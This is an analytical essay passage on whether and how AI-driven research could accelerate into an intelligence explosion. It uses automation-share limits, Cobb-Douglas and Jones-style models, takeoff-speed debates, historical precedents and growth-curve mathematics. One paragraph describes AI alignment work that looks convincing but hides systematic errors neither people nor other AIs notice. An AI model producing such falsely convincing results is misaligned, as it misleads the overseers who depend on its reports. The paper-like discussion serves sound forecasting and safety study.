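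AI labour grows at the same rate throughout the example, which contains no feedback. Yet the total changes very little in the second year and rises sharply in the fourth. This apparent break comes from adding a fast-growing quantity to a large fixed one.

The break also depends on the size of the human workforce. With the same AI but 100,000 people in the field, it would come two years later. It would also come in the third year if the 1,000 researchers' worth of AI labour came from a million copies that each did a thousandth of a researcher's work (assuming that so many weak researchers add up to strong ones, which Tadepalli doubts). This is a reason to expect visible change around when the total amounts of AI and human labour are similar, which could be well before or well after AI can do everything a researcher does.

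### The last tasks people hold

Adding up labour in this way assumes that AI can take on any part of the work. Suppose it can't, and that nothing can speed up the parts it leaves to people. If a project takes 100 days and AI reduces 50 of them to nothing, the other 50 remain, and the project goes at most twice as fast. Automating 90% of the work allows at most 10 times the speed, and automating 99% allows at most 100 times. In general, with a fraction $x$ of the work automated, the limit is

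$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

The limit on the speed-up disappears only when the last research task is automated. This is the best argument for treating parity with human researchers as special, because a single task that AI can't do could limit what even an enormous amount of AI labour achieves.

But the formula also allows large speed-ups before parity. Each halving of the human share doubles the limit on the speed-up, so a laboratory could speed up tenfold and then a hundredfold with people still doing essential work. At a hundred times the old speed, a year's research takes less than four days. If AI progress moved at that pace, it would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, even before parity.

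How much the last tasks matter also depends on how much AI labour is available. In the fourth year of the example, the field has 1,000 people and AI equivalent to 10,000 researchers. If AI can do half the tasks, all the people move to the other half and the field works at twice its original speed, with much of the AI labour idle. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the speed is five times the original, and at 91% it is eleven times. Automating the remaining 9% then adds nothing, because 1,000 people are just enough to do those tasks as fast as AI does the rest. Tadepalli derives the general rule that further automation raises research output only until AI's share of the tasks matches its share of the labour.

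So the last tasks become more valuable as AI labour becomes more abundant. With 2,000 people and 2 million AI researchers, the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, an AI able to do 99% of the work would multiply research effort by a hundred, and one able to do all of it would multiply effort by a thousand. Discoveries would rise by less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Automating the last 1% of tasks would therefore bring a tenfold jump in effort at parity, but the acceleration would already be very large by then, so parity could hardly be its beginning.

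All of this assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for a shortage of work on another, but in research some substitution is probably possible. A laboratory short of people who can pick good ideas might use cheap AI labour to test many mediocre ones. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats $1/(1-x)$ as the minimum effect of automation, which a laboratory gets if AI only matches people on each task. His best guess for the maximum, with unlimited AI labour, is the cube of that figure. Tadepalli's baseline assumes slightly less substitution between tasks and gives an exponent of about 2.6.

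| Share of tasks automated | Limit with no substitution | Limit in Tadepalli's baseline | Limit in Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 35 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The bottom row assumes unlimited AI labour, which no laboratory will have, so it is not a forecast. The table shows how sensitive the argument is to a quantity that nobody has measured well. Davidson calls his own evidence on it only weakly relevant. Tadepalli takes the baseline value from a model of AI's effect on the wider economy and varies it from no substitution to considerably more than Davidson assumes.

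Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. Automating 26% of the tasks would allow at most 1.35 times the research effort with no substitution between tasks, or about 2.5 times with Davidson's exponent. AI also helps people with tasks that it can't complete alone, so the total effect could be larger than either estimate.

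### The climb from partial to full automation

Davidson also simulated the transition from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

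In Davidson's best-guess scenario, this approach to parity takes about 12 years if only human investment rises, and about 5 if AI also speeds up research as it takes over more of the tasks. So on this model, partial automation makes the approach roughly two and a half times as fast. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median time with AI speeding up research was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 10 months and a tenth over 12 years. Davidson focused on this period because he thought a fast takeoff was more likely to start then than after parity. But he also expected superintelligence to follow full automation in less than a year.

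The model is from June 2023, and some of its inputs are now outdated. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, while recent estimates put the doubling time at a year or less. A more basic limitation is that Davidson assumed the share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly with effective compute, so the model can't produce a long delay while one hard task remains unautomated, followed by a sudden acceleration. Although the model shows that an acceleration could build before parity, it isn't evidence against a jump at parity.

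Davidson suggests that the speed-up could start closer to parity, because handing part of a job to AI often means redesigning the rest. If the redesign is enough trouble, employers may wait, and an AI good enough to be worth adopting for a fifth of the work might be only slightly less capable than one that could do everything. Partial automation would then be a short phase just before full automation. The need to redesign work hasn't held companies back much in AI development, where they know their own workflows well and most of the work is digital. Anthropic, for one, already leaves about a quarter of this work to AI under broad supervision.

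### How much automation would be enough

A higher speed is different from a self-sustaining acceleration, so the limits above don't locate the sustaining threshold. For that, one has to know how strongly research effort responds to each further gain in AI labour. A convenient middle case is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics in which plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another:

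$$R = H^{1-a} M^{a}$$

$R$ is research effort, $H$ is human labour, $M$ is AI labour, and $a$ is the automated share. If the human staff stays the same and AI labour doubles, research effort rises by a factor of $2^a$. Full automation sustains an acceleration when the returns to research effort, $r$, exceed one. With an automated share of $a$, only that part of each gain in AI labour reaches research effort, so the condition becomes $r \times a > 1$, or

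$$a > \frac{1}{r}$$

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The threshold is an automated share of 83% when $r$ is 1.2 and 53% when it is 1.9. If $r$ were 0.8, the share would have to be 125%, so no amount of automation would be enough.

A small difference in the automated share can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If $r$ is 1.9 and we ignore duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 44% harder. With an automated share of 60%, research effort rises by 52%, and the next doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. With a share of 50%, effort rises by 41%, and the next doubling takes about 2% longer.

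In this model, parity is the threshold only if $r$ is exactly one. If $r$ is higher, the acceleration can sustain itself while people still do a substantial share of the work. If $r$ is lower, reaching parity does not affect whether the acceleration lasts.

The same formula applies to the field of 1,000 researchers, where AI can do any task and the relevant share is AI's part of total labour. With $r$ at 1.2, that share passes the threshold of 83% when AI adds the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. With $r$ at 1.9, about 1,100 are enough. This share rises automatically as AI's labour grows, whereas AI's weight in the Cobb-Douglas case stays fixed until AI can do more tasks.

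If tasks substitute less well than in the Cobb-Douglas case, AI's weight falls as its labour becomes plentiful, because the human tasks increasingly hold back the work. Automating a fixed share of tasks is then not enough, and the share left to people has to keep shrinking. Tadepalli estimates whether it is shrinking fast enough from the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the longest horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

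After excluding the part of this growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. That raises the limit on research effort elevenfold, though doubling it would be enough. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, the human-only share shrank fast enough in 85%. AI's efficiency at the tasks it could already do also had to improve fast enough, and both conditions held in 49%. Tasks that only people could do were the sole obstacle in 7% of the runs, while slow efficiency gains were the sole obstacle in 37%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, but the comparison still counts against the idea that a speed-up must wait until AI can do every research task.

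Other industries can also make up for a shortfall in software. Davidson's later paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek links research sectors much as Burtsev links labs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its condition is that the spectral radius of a table of elasticities between sectors must exceed one, which has the same form as Burtsev's condition.

A stripped-down case with two sectors shows what this means for parity. Suppose research in software and in chips both follow the Cobb-Douglas function, and a fixed budget buys better chips as they appear. The condition then reduces to a sum:

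$$r_{\text{software}} \times a_{\text{software}} + r_{\text{chips}} \times a_{\text{chips}} > 1$$

For chips, Davidson's 2023 report estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If $r$ for software is 0.8, fully automating software research contributes 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. Automating 5% of chip research as well adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05. Automating 70% of software research and 10% of chip research gives 1.06, so the combined loop can cross the threshold before AI is near parity with human researchers in either sector.

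The five doublings came from spending on equipment as well as researchers, so the example overstates what AI labour alone could do. New chips also take years to reach the computers that run AI. But the pattern resembles the four economists' own simulation, in which 5% automation elsewhere was enough once AI did all the software research. Chan and colleagues read the paper as showing that fast enough automation could in principle overcome task bottlenecks, but they point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

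### One name for many abilities

Tadepalli's estimate has to rank all research tasks by length and assume that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. "Human research ability" would then be a definite point that AI passes once. AI's progress so far has been much less orderly. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the weakest branches of AI. Instead, programming became one of the first parts of AI research in which AI did most of the work.

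The abilities can be at very different levels even within AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery of the user's opinions. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score from benchmarks whose questions the agent never saw. The best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on another benchmark that the agents had not been targeting, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

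For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the people. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results.

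Chen and colleagues make clear that the contest was uneven. People submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it reflects luck as well as skill. People had also already done an important part of the research by deciding which behaviours to study and building the benchmarks that measured them. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. The result is strong evidence that AI can find methods that beat experienced researchers' first ideas when a reliable score exists, but it doesn't show how well AI would choose what to score.

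A related skill is telling which ideas are promising. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed in experiments. A model can learn to predict the outcome of a defined experiment from plenty of past results, but the worth of a research question may never be scored. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people solve in hours or days. So even on technical tasks with a clear right answer, AI can be better than people at some and worse at others.

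Human parity requires AI to match people at every research task, so AI reaches it only when it matches them at the last one. By then, AI may have been far better than people at most research tasks for years. How much this last step matters depends on how important the remaining task is to research and whether people can keep doing it fast enough.

If the remaining human task is judging research, it may become a larger share of the work as the rest takes less time. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, benchmarks automatically sorted through the 150 or so methods for each behaviour. Without benchmarks, a person who spent an hour on each method would need almost four working weeks to review what five agents produced in two days. The human share of the work would then rise because AI had become more productive, and models in which that share shrinks steadily would be too optimistic.

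A laboratory could avoid the queue by letting AI judge the work as well, but it might then believe it had automated a task when it hadn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. AI's work on these tasks might be convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The measured share of automated work would then rise, but some of the apparent progress would be false, and later research would build on the false results.

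## Weighing the precedents from evolution, research and technology

The models leave open how much extra research a gain in AI ability produces and how much harder the next gain becomes. Nobody has seen AI go from weak to far above human level, so people on both sides usually argue from the evolution of the human brain, the history of research, the growth of world population and past inventions. Each of these shows how one quantity changes with another, but often not how AI progress depends on AI ability.

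### From ape brains to human brains

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have worked out how to reach the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that modest changes to a mind can bring very large returns. Evolution got from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, to *Homo sapiens* in about five million years, without a hundredfold increase in brain size and without later steps taking ten times as long as earlier ones. By his markers, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million.

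Other fossils would give other intervals, so Yudkowsky adds an argument from energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on slightly less energy would lead brains to shrink, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Brains grew instead, so better mental "software" must have made more "hardware" worth the energy it used.

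One reply is that natural selection may have come to focus on brains, so that each gain took more and more selection. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did, and that the returns may have been no better than linear. But a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the population. If each improvement in thinking had brought a tiny advantage, most of the improvements would have died out. (Small improvements might still have brought outsized rewards, for instance if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest.)

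This is decent evidence about how quickly brains became harder to improve, which is roughly what $\beta$ describes for technology. It counts against the view that every step in intelligence must be exponentially harder than the last. But evolution had no comparable feedback, because *Homo erectus* did not design its own descendants. Yudkowsky adds the feedback by arguing that if blind selection could improve brains at a steady pace, a designer that gets better with each improvement should go faster and faster.

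That seems reasonable for the part of the curve that evolution covered, which stops at humans. Yudkowsky extends the curve because he sees no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past that point, and because human minds look badly designed in many ways. Most people, for example, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. So there is probably room for improvement above the human level, but that doesn't show how fast an AI would find those improvements.

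### How much of the gap is culture

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks a mind becomes intelligent only together with a body, surroundings and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language, probably of fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. Chollet concludes that a superhuman brain in today's world would achieve little more than a smart person does, because otherwise people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional power. He thinks civilisation as a whole is what improves AI, and that this loop has long been running and has produced only linear progress.

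In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argues that we can learn little about larger changes from the differences between people, because no genius has had a brain 100 times as large as the average or 10,000 times as fast. He compares Chollet's reasoning to concluding from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees that no human could walk on the Moon. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and passed all human players within three days.

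The Go example is weaker than it looks because AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of the game to generate as much experience as it needed, while AI researchers have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky makes some allowance for this, guessing that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. That implies an elasticity of about 0.57. If we use this figure for $\lambda$ in the standard model, the acceleration sustains itself only if $\beta$ is below 0.57. So even if brains do limit progress, which Chollet denies, he could still be right that there would be no explosion.

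Yudkowsky himself points out that culture also raises a problem for the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans are far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. If people achieve a thousand times as much as chimpanzees, and shared knowledge accounts for a factor of 200, better brains account for a factor of only 5. And learning to share knowledge may be a one-time gain. Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely learned to share knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another as AIs could. He also gives the counter-argument that going from no sharing to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

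Language models make this objection stronger. They learn from a large part of civilisation's written knowledge before they do any research, so they already have much of the gain that came from joining a culture.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answers the chimpanzee comparison differently, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. In humans, that ability was almost a side effect of changes that helped individuals survive and reproduce, so a small change could bring a huge gain. But AI developers push for useful abilities at every stage, so an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

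Christiano's answer depends on how thorough AI developers are. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argues that such changes to chimpanzees probably existed, since humans did evolve. If AI developers missed an equally simple change to their own systems for years, its discovery could bring a jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* sets out to criticise Christiano's answer but ends up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast rise.

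### Weaker systems come first

The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky leaned towards the view that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to start by doing a small, expensive part of the world's thinking and to speed up economic growth gradually as it became cheaper. Even a human-level AI would contribute at most a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, because most improvements would come from the wider economy.

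There are precedents both for a leader pulling away and for others keeping up. Knowledge crosses borders, which helps poorer countries catch up and has kept the leading country from pulling far ahead. The genetic changes that improved human brains never reached chimpanzees, which fell further and further behind. AI labs copy one another's methods, so at present they are more like countries than species. These precedents bear on who benefits from an acceleration, but they don't settle whether there will be one, because labs that share their results can sustain an acceleration together even if none of them could do so alone.

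Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 post, revisiting some of the old arguments and adding new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as large an effect. The worse version should therefore come first, and the world should already be changing rapidly when the better one arrives. Similarly, an AI slightly too weak to improve itself quickly should still be able to improve itself slowly.

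This is an argument for a gradual onset, even though Christiano called the scenario he expected a "slow takeoff". He defined that as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times the usual rate. Hanson's gradual transition leads to an economy that doubles in between a month and a year. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term because people will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

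A gradual onset can bring powerful AI sooner. Suppose a very capable AI is ten years of unaided research away. If weaker systems are no help, it takes ten years. If they instead double the speed of research after the first four years' worth of work, and raise it to five times the original for the last three, the work takes $4 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 6.1$ years. The gradual path is almost four years shorter because the speed-up starts earlier.

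Events since 2018 fit the gradual view of the onset fairly well. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026, while people still did essential parts of the research. This would not have happened if AI had been like chimpanzees, almost useless until just before it overtook people. The evidence counts less against a steep rise later on, since Christiano's argument allows one as long as weaker systems have large effects first.

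### Research that keeps getting harder

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives figures for how quickly research uses up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

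For computer chips, Thorstad cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept up Moore's law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. But keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

For chips, the rise in research effort is evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it sounds like strong evidence against one. Chip performance, measured by transistor count, doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only a little over four doublings. On the steady path of Jones's equation, this makes $r$ about 5, which agrees with Davidson's estimate from spending on chip research. To keep the pace constant, the industry needed only about 14% more research effort after each doubling of performance. If the researchers had been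 AIs running on a fixed number of those chips, each doubling would have given the industry about 100% more researchers.

The comparison is too favorable to AI, because chip research also needs expensive equipment. But it shows why "ideas get harder to find" can't settle whether an acceleration would sustain itself. The phrase means that $\beta$ is above zero, but a self-sustaining acceleration requires only that $\beta$ be smaller than $\lambda$. For algorithms, the size of the gap between the two has to be estimated from the history of AI research itself.

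Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than self-sustaining acceleration, namely that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Over that much growth, even a small fall in research productivity compounds into a large one, and a single process that nobody can speed up may hold back the rest. He accepts that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore strongest against a very long explosion, and much weaker against a shorter one that compresses several years of progress into a single year.

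He also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

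Much of this depends on the choice of scale. On the rating scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much more research a lab gets from the improvement, which a chess rating doesn't show.

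### Growth that rose with population

Over much longer periods, growth sped up even though ideas were presumably getting harder to find. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of human history, the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to the population itself. His explanation was that more people came up with more technology, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age, and found that those that started with more people had more advanced technology when they came back into contact.

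The loop has the same form as the one for AI researchers, with people in place of copies of a program. If $P$ is population and $k$ is a constant, then

$$\dot{P} = kP^2, \qquad \frac{\dot{P}}{P} = kP$$

This is singular growth, but it can be very slow for a long time. If a population of 10 million starts out growing by 0.01% a year, the first doubling takes 5,000 years, and all the later doublings fit into the next 5,000. People living in the first few thousand years would have seen almost no change, although the acceleration was self-sustaining from the start.

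The acceleration in human population growth did not last. Thorstad recounts that a model from 1960 extrapolated it to an infinite population by 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad takes this as a warning against projecting any accelerating trend far into the future.

The warning is fair, but AI's loop may not end the way this one did. Population growth slowed largely because people who became richer chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. A lab with more efficient software can run more copies of it. AI's loop could still end for another reason, for example if the extra copies had no computing power left for their experiments.

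Kremer's and Bloom's findings are compatible. For most of history, new ideas increased the number of people searching for further ideas by enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding them. In modern economies this effect has been much weaker, and AI could restore it.

### Jumps in past technology

If AI research began to accelerate only when AI reached some critical level, the first visible sign might be a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for past jumps of this kind. Its researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused one, found historical data on a relevant measure, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each advance came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800, the rise would have taken 100 years at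 the earlier rate, so the advance is 95 years early.

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred. Many of these jumps were in trends too patchy to extrapolate with confidence. Excluding those, the researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. At least one such event occurred in 32% of the trends. Because the researchers had looked for trends with jumps, they treat this figure as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Separately, *a prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

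In the study's two AI trends, neither chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor image recognition with AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known contest in 2012, showed a jump of ten or more years' progress. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that a large jump near human-level AI is more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies, though it regards the matter as open.

A low rate of jumps is evidence against a sudden start, but it is weak evidence about steepness, because an intelligence explosion could follow a smooth curve, with each month only slightly faster than the last. Changes in the rate of growth are more relevant to steepness, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found relatively sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any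 known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of a new compound in 1987. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

The study also includes the size of the British navy's largest warships, which followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades. Such a curve can fit the past well and still be a bad forecast, as it was for population.

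### What precedents can say about the threshold

Most of these precedents bear on how steep progress might be once it speeds up or how long it might last, and a few on where a threshold could lie.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows that a threshold can lie well past the point where a new technology matches an old one. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liners, but it couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range. When one crossed the ocean non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a ship, and the record crossing time fell sharply. The width of the Atlantic determined when that happened. Similarly, an AI that lacked one essential research skill could be far better than people at everything else by the time it acquired that skill. The precedent makes such a late threshold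 plausible, but it gives no reason to think AI research has one.

Population growth is evidence that acceleration doesn't require any change in ability. On Kremer's account, more minds and better tools were enough to keep growth accelerating for thousands of years, even though people became no more intelligent. But those minds were all human, so this can't show whether a large number of weaker ones would be enough.

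Evolution bears most directly on whether the human level of intelligence is special. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that intelligence is extremely unlikely to evolve, and that we see only the lucky case because we are its result. If evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, theory suggests that on a planet where it succeeded, those steps would be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. The few million years between apes and humans are so short that they are unlikely to include one, so any such step probably came much earlier, perhaps before mice. This is some evidence against a great barrier just below human ability, but only weak evidence about AI, because engineers can easily build some things that evolution almost never produced, such as wheels.

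Yudkowsky also expects any self-improving mind without outside help either to get stuck or to take off, with only a narrow range of ability between the two. But human researchers can keep improving a system that would get stuck by itself, so a lab could spend years in that range, with AI contributing more and more. Even if the range is narrow, it could lie below or above human ability.

The nuclear chain reaction is the best precedent for a sharp threshold, but nobody could have located that threshold from the history of explosives. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight over the previous thousand years. Fermi calculated from the behaviour of neutrons in uranium that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for AI research, because the inputs are still too uncertain.

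## Telling a steep curve from a gradual one

Crossing the sustaining threshold means that progress keeps speeding up. It doesn't determine how steep the rise becomes or whether it has an end date. Ord sorts the possibilities in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starting from the power law that economists use:

$$\dot{A} = kA^{g}$$

Here $A$ is AI ability, $k$ is a constant and $g$ is the growth exponent, which is $1+\lambda-\beta$ in Jones's equation when AI does all the research. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-g}$ times as long as the one before. If $g$ is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer, so growth is slower than exponential. If $g$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If $g$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time, so growth is singular, meaning that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

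Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time can still be gradual. If the first doubling takes a year and $g$ is 1.001, each later doubling takes 0.07% less time than the one before, and growth reaches infinity after about 1,440 years.

Ord's exception to the power laws, $\dot{A} = A\log A$, speeds up forever without an end date. The table compares it with three power laws, giving the length of each doubling in months, with the first always taking a year. (For $A\log A$, ability starts at 2 units.)

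| Doubling | $g = 0.5$ | $g = 1$ | $A\log A$ | $g = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 17.0 | 12 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 24.0 | 12 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4th | 33.9 | 12 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 48.0 | 12 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | no limit | 41 |

The $A\log A$ curve completes its fifth doubling almost three months before the singular curve does. The singular curve then overtakes it and reaches infinity in month 41, by which time the $A\log A$ curve has risen about 800-fold. The $A\log A$ curve completes its hundredth doubling in less than seven years, so it would not seem gradual to anyone living through it.

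To find out whether a curve is singular, add up the time it needs for every step of the climb. At a speed of $f(A)$, a small gain $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb from a starting level $A_0$ takes

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite and $f(A)$ stays positive as $A$ increases, growth is singular and $t^{*}$ is the end date. For $f(A) = A^2$, starting from 1, the integral is 1. For $f(A) = A\log A$, the time needed to reach a level $A$ grows like $\log\log A$, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so there is no end date. There is also none for $A\log A\,\log\log A$, but there is one for $A(\log A)^{2}$.

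The test depends on the whole curve, so a fast stretch in one place can make up for a slow one elsewhere. It also gives little information about the level of ability at any particular date. Suppose $f(A) = e^{A}$ and ability starts at zero, rising at first by one unit a year. Ability reaches infinity after exactly a year, but one second before that it is only about 17.

### Whether discoveries add or multiply

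A simple model suggests that an intelligence explosion, or even exponential growth, would require research without any diminishing returns, which would make AI design a very unusual creative activity. Suppose an AI does its own research, so that research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's intelligence, $I$, and intelligence depends on the total research done so far, $R$. If $I = R$, intelligence grows exponentially. If returns diminish, it grows more slowly: as the square of time if $I = R^{2/3}$, and linearly if $I = \sqrt{R}$. If $I = \log R$, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

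The usual reply is that $I = R$ is less extreme than it appears. It means that every discovery adds the same amount to intelligence, however capable the AI already is. But a better training method typically cuts costs by some percentage, and the gains from successive methods multiply.

Two hypothetical AIs each need a month for their first discovery, and each works faster in proportion to its ability. The first gains as much ability from each discovery as it had at the start. Its discoveries take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times have no finite total, and its ability grows exponentially. The second gains 10% in ability from each discovery. It falls behind at first, with discoveries taking 1 month, 0.91, 0.83 and so on, but these times add up to a finite total. Its growth is therefore singular, meaning that its ability would become infinite after 11 months.

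The reply is also incomplete, because it assumes that the hundredth discovery takes no more research than the first. If each discovery needs 10% more research than the last, that cancels the 10% speed-up from each discovery, so every discovery takes a month and growth is exponential. If each needs 15% more, progress slows.

So the argument about adding and multiplying depends on the comparison in the standard model between what a discovery contributes and how much harder it makes the next one. The power of $R$ in the simple model is $r$, the returns to research effort, and anyone who sets it below one has assumed the conclusion. The history of computer chips implies a value of about 5. Eth and Davidson of Forethought also treat software progress as multiplicative, with a typical idea improving efficiency by some proportion, but they still have to estimate $r$ from data.

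### How long each round takes

In all these equations, an improvement starts helping with research the moment someone finds it. In practice, the lab first has to test it, train a model with it and start using that model. The generation time is how long one round of this loop takes, and Ord thinks it has received far too little attention.

He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the howl well. A round of AI development, by contrast, can last months or years.

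Singular growth is impossible if every round takes the same time, or if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. The rule $f(A) = A^2$ gives singular growth in a smooth model but only doubly exponential growth when rounds have a fixed length.

The doubling time, which people more often track, can hide this. Suppose each round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Ability rises about 33,000-fold in two years, and if the pattern continued, it would keep growing without ever becoming infinite. The doubling time is 6 months in the first round, then 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. Someone who knew only those figures might extend the series, add it up, and wrongly predict infinite ability after a year.

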